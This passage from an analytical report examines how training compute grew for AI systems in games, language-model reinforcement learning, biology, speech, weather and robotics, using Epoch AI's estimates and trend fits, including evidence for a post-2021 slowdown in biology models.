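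Epoch AI probably estimated AlphaStar's training compute from chip time. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's AI chips. At 30–50% utilization, that comes to roughly 5e22 to 8e22 FLOP if a "TPU" is one chip, or four times as much if it is a board of four chips. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1e23 FLOP lies between the two ranges. For OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, Epoch AI's table doesn't explain how the compute was estimated, so it is unclear whether the figure includes practice matches.

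Excluding self-play matters much less for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, because neither runs a tree search before each action. Choosing an action takes about one forward pass, and training on it once takes the equivalent of three. Including self-play would therefore add about a third to their operation counts, rather than multiplying them by 500 as it does for AlphaGo Zero. Both systems are best compared with AlphaGo Zero's higher figure, which includes self-play. On that basis, AlphaStar used about a third as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but by Epoch AI's listed figures it used about 170 times as much.

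### Game systems since 2019

No later game system in Epoch AI's list used as much compute as AlphaStar. OpenAI Five came closest, and the largest since OpenAI Five is DeepMind's Student of Games, from December 2021, at 3.7e22 FLOP. The last entry with a games label is DreamerV3, from January 2023, at 2.2e20 FLOP. The language model Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, used about 350 times as much compute as AlphaStar.

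In Epoch AI's figures, the training compute of the largest game systems grew about 4.0x a year from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaStar, much like other domains, and peaked in 2019. If AlphaGo Zero's self-play is counted, the peak moves back to 2017, and no game system has reached that level since. Epoch AI may also be missing self-play by other programs, so even the 2019 peak is uncertain.

One reason for the decline is that training a strong player came to require less compute. In the 2026 interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang credits the open-source program KataGo with a 40-fold cut in the compute needed to train a strong Go program from scratch. Liu and Wang removed search from training in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026). Their program, QZero, reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's after five months of training on seven GPUs.

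Nobody trained a larger game-playing system, probably because Go, poker and StarCraft programs were already at or near the top human level and the largest labs had more to gain from language. Efficiency gains alone do not explain it, since language developers used theirs to train bigger models.

### Language models that learn from their own outputs

Reinforcement learning raises the same counting question for language models. A model writes answers to problems, a scoring method rates them, and gradient updates make high-scoring answers more likely. As in self-play, the model produces its own training data.

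However, the compute used for each piece of data can vary widely. Dwarkesh Podcast, which published the interview with Jang, notes that AlphaGo's search suggests a better action at every move, while simple reinforcement learning for language models has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to a correct answer. But this kind of reinforcement learning does not need 1,600 simulations for each token, as AlphaGo's search does for each move.

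A language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, by the standard formula. If developers train once on everything the model writes, generation adds only a third to the compute of the gradient updates. If they keep one answer in ten for training, generation takes more than three times as much compute as the updates.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how this could affect the published figures. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it from its V3 model, largely through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists V3 at 3.4e24 FLOP and R1 at 4.0e24, so the additional training increased the total by about 18%. Epoch AI does not specify in the table whether that includes the compute R1 used to generate its practice answers.

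## Biology, speech and other smaller domains

Biology is the best studied of the smaller domains, partly because people worry that biological models could help someone design a pathogen. In October 2023 the White House ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for other models was 1e26 FLOP, a thousand times higher.

### The early estimate for biology

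Biological sequence models learn from DNA, RNA or the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024) reports that the compute used to train them had grown 8–10x a year over the previous six years. Training compute had grown about 4x a year for vision models and about 10x for language models. These figures make growth in biology and language roughly equal, although an appendix describes biology's as notably faster.

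Training compute for biology models varied so much that a single line fitted the data poorly. Epoch AI therefore dropped the smallest 20%, 30% or 40% of models in each one-year window and fitted a line to the rest. The three fits gave growth of between 8.7x and 10.4x a year. Epoch AI said there was no principled way to choose the cutoff, but the choice made little difference.

The largest model in the survey was xTrimoPGLM-100B, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research published in July 2023. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion amino-acid tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 1e11 × 1e12 = 6.0e23 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of notable models gives 6.2e23. Either estimate is about six times the White House threshold, but only about twice the compute of GPT-3, which was three years older.

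One weakness of the early estimate is that it put very different kinds of models on one trend line. Protein language models are trained on huge numbers of raw sequences, much as GPT-3 was trained on text. Specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, are built for narrower tasks. The top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the specialized models, so a change in the mix could distort the pooled trend.

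### Evidence for a slowdown

*Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described a rapid rise in compute from 2017 to 2021 and a relative slowdown afterward. Epoch AI tested for this slowdown with a dataset of 361 biology models, 163 of which had compute estimates. It split these 163 into 66 protein and DNA language models and 97 specialized models, then kept only those that were among the four largest of their kind when they came out. This left 18 language models and 17 specialized ones.

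Epoch AI then fitted each group with a straight line and with a line that bends once, trying the bend in every month that left at least five models on each side. Growth after the best-fitting bend was 3.7x a year for protein language models and 2.2x for specialized models. The intervals below come from repeating the process on 1,000 resamples of the data.

| Models kept | Language: break | Language: growth after break | Specialized: break | Specialized: growth after break |
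|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 1 | May 2021 | 4.0x (2.0 to 7.5) | Dec 2020 | 2.3x (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Largest 4 | May 2021 | 3.7x (2.0 to 6.0) | May 2022 | 2.2x (1.1 to 7.4) |
| Largest 10 | Sep 2021 | 2.7x (0.7 to 8.3) | Dec 2022 | 4.3x (0.3 to 22) |

The result for protein language models is fairly stable. For specialized models, the date of the break moves by two years, and the growth rate nearly doubles when the sample includes the ten largest models. Some of those ten are far from the frontier.

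All but one of the intervals also include 4.7x a year, the growth rate Epoch AI found for notable models across all domains. The exception is the interval for the single largest specialized model, which has an upper bound of 4.4x. So even if growth in biology did slow, it may only have slowed to the overall rate.

The statistical case for any break is weak. Epoch AI compared a straight line with a bent one using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters and for which lower scores are better. The bent line scored 2.09 lower for protein language models and 6.67 lower for specialized ones. But the 90% intervals for these differences, −37.04 to 4.18 and −39.0 to 4.05 respectively, both include zero, so the straight line did better in some of the resamples.

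Epoch AI also tried requiring at least three or eight models on each side of the break, instead of five. The best dates stayed at May 2021 and May 2022. This is only limited evidence that the dates are reliable, because with 17 specialized models, a minimum of eight on each side forces the break to fall near the middle.

Missing models could also affect the measured trend. Epoch AI searched the literature systematically only from 2020 onward, and included earlier models only if they were already well known. It argues that gaps do not explain the slowdown, since people would probably have noticed an unusually large model. But the first four models of each kind count as the four largest however small they are, so a few tiny early entries could exaggerate the growth before the break. In the notable list, protein models went from UDSMProt's 6.4e17 FLOP in September 2019 to ProtBERT-BFD's 3.9e22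 in May 2021, a 60,000-fold rise in 20 months. This looks more like developers with far bigger budgets entering the field than a sustainable growth rate.

Errors in individual estimates are probably a smaller problem. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* estimates the training compute of DNABERT, a DNA model, by both standard methods. Chip time gives 1.4e20 FLOP and counting operations gives 8.1e19 FLOP, a difference of less than a factor of two.

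The AlphaFold series is consistent with a slowdown among specialized models, though it has only three main versions. The first AlphaFold took 1.0e20 FLOP to train, AlphaFold 2 took 3.0e21, and AlphaFold 3, from May 2024, took 4.1e22. If AlphaFold 2 is dated to November 2020, as in Epoch AI's notable list, training compute grew 48x a year from the first version to the second and 2.1x a year from the second to the third. If it is dated to July 2021, as in the 2024 survey, those rates become 9.7x and 2.5x. Both estimates for the later period are close to the fitted 2.2x a year.

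### Biology models since 2024

| Language model | Released | Learns from | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtBERT-BFD | May 2021 | Proteins | 3.9e22 |
| ESM2-15B | Jul 2022 | Proteins | 7.4e22 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Jul 2023 | Proteins | 6.2e23 |
| ESM3 (98B) | Jun 2024 | Proteins | 1.1e24 |
| Evo 2 (40B) | Feb 2025 | DNA | 2.3e24 |
| EDEN (largest) | Jan 2026 | DNA | 2.0e24 |
| ESMC 6B | May 2026 | Proteins | 2.4e23 |

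EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 was the first of these models to pass 1e24 FLOP. Arc Institute's Evo 2, released as a preprint in February 2025, then became the largest by training compute. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that the model has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA base. They estimate its training compute at 2.25e24 FLOP.

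Neither of the two newer models in the table used more compute. Basecamp Research, a biotechnology company, reported 1.95e24 FLOP for the largest of its EDEN models and called this comparable to GPT-4-class models, but Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 11 times as high. The EDEN figure is plausible, since *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion tokens, which works out at 1.6e24 FLOP. The largest version of Biohub's *ESMC*, part of the ESM family, used 2.37e23 FLOP, less than a quarter of ESM3's compute.

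The slowdown among language models therefore seems to have held, and growth may have slowed further. The largest runs grew about 2.9x a year from ProtBERT-BFD, which came out in the month of the estimated break, to Evo 2. If they had kept growing 3.7x a year after Evo 2, a model would have reached about 7e24 FLOP by January 2026, when EDEN came out. These comparisons are between single models, so one large unpublished run could change them.

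There is no newer regression to settle the matter. Epoch AI has since built a database of 1,196 biology models released since about September 2024, but it could estimate compute for only a small subset and did not fit a new trend. The estimates range from 1e17 to 1e24 FLOP, and the largest runs used about one-hundredth of the compute of the largest AI training runs overall. Epoch AI also has little information about the models drug companies train in-house.

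For specialized models, the recent trend depends on how analysts treat models that build on other models. Biohub's ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures, uses the language model ESMC 6B as a fixed component. Epoch AI's rule for pretrained components would put ESMFold2 at 2.4e23 FLOP or more, about six times the compute of AlphaFold 3 two years earlier. This implies growth of at least 2.4x a year, again close to the fitted rate, but most of the added compute may have been used to train ESMC 6B. About one in five models in the newer database is a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and 58 of these start from the ESM-2 family.

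Epoch AI thinks data limits biology models more than compute does, and the figures for proteins support this. The 2024 survey counted about 7 billion known protein sequences, or roughly 1.4 trillion amino acids. A model with 100 billion parameters could train on all of them once with 8.4e23 FLOP, less than ESM3 used. ESM3 probably repeated its data, since a single pass over the 771 billion tokens that Brixi and colleagues list for it would account for less than half of its compute.

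DNA data is more plentiful. Evo 2's dataset has 8.8 trillion bases, and this abundance may be why the two largest models in the table are trained on DNA. Specialized models that need measured protein structures have far less data. The main public archive held about 213,000 structures at the time of the survey and was growing 6.5% a year.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the total stock of protein sequences was nearly ten times what the largest training runs had used, so developers still had unused data. Many of those sequences closely resemble one another, so the useful stock is smaller. Biohub trained ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences, already a large share of the total stock of 7 billion.

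### Speech

Epoch AI's notable list has compute figures for only nine models with speech as their sole label.

| Speech model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DistBelief Speech | Dec 2012 | 3.1e17 |
| ReLU-Speech | May 2013 | 1.3e17 |
| TC-DNN-BLSTM-DNN | Apr 2015 | 1.9e17 |
| Big-Little Net (speech) | Jul 2018 | 4.3e17 |
| ContextNet + Noisy Student | Jan 2020 | 8.2e21 |
| Conformer + Wav2vec 2.0 + Noisy Student | Oct 2020 | 7.6e21 |
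| wav2vec 2.0 LARGE | Oct 2020 | 3.9e21 |
| HuBERT | Jul 2021 | 5.5e21 |
| Whisper | Sep 2022 | 4.2e21 |

Training compute for these speech models stayed within a factor of about three from 2012 to 2018, rose 19,000-fold in the next 18 months, and then stopped rising. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, used about half as much as Google's ContextNet had almost three years earlier. That difference is within the margin of error of even Epoch AI's most confident estimates, so the later values are better read as a plateau than a decline.

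Nine models are too few for a reliable growth rate. Compute grew 4.2x a year from DistBelief Speech to ContextNet, but only 2.6x a year from DistBelief Speech to Whisper. From ContextNet to Whisper, it fell slightly. The jump may also be partly due to missing records, because Epoch AI covers audio less thoroughly than language or vision, and the list has no speech models between April 2015 and July 2018.

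Larger speech systems may exist that nobody has documented. Speech has also moved into general models, as vision did. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has the speech label and four others. Training it took 3.8e25 FLOP, about 9,000 times as much as Whisper. Grok 4 also has the speech label, and counting it would put growth since Whisper at about 65x a year, but including general models is as misleading for speech as it is for vision.

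### Weather and robotics

There are too few weather models, which Epoch AI files under Earth science, to estimate a trend. Google's MetNet (March 2020) took 9.5e18 FLOP to train, Huawei's Pangu-Weather (July 2023) took 4.0e22, and Google DeepMind's FGN (June 2025) took 9.6e21. Training compute grew about 13x a year from MetNet to Pangu-Weather, but 3.8x a year from MetNet to FGN.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to 14 leading models that control robot arms and hands. The fitted line rises about 4.5x a year, but its 90% band at the start of 2018 runs from 2.2e18 to 3.5e20 FLOP, a 160-fold range. The values also depend heavily on the compute used to train the language models that some robotics models build on. Google's PaLM-SayCan (August 2022) is listed at 2.5e24 FLOP, four times as much as Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 (June 2025, 5.8e23 FLOP), because its figure includes the training of PaLM, a language model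 it used without retraining. Among ten models that Epoch AI checked, GR00T-N1.5 used the most compute for robotics itself, about 1e23 FLOP.

Those totals leave out the compute used for simulation and for generating training data, the same problem that self-play raises in Go. Nvidia used its Cosmos video models to produce data for GR00T-N1, an earlier version that took 1.4e23 FLOP to train. The largest Cosmos model took about 3e24 FLOP, roughly 20 times as much as GR00T-N1.
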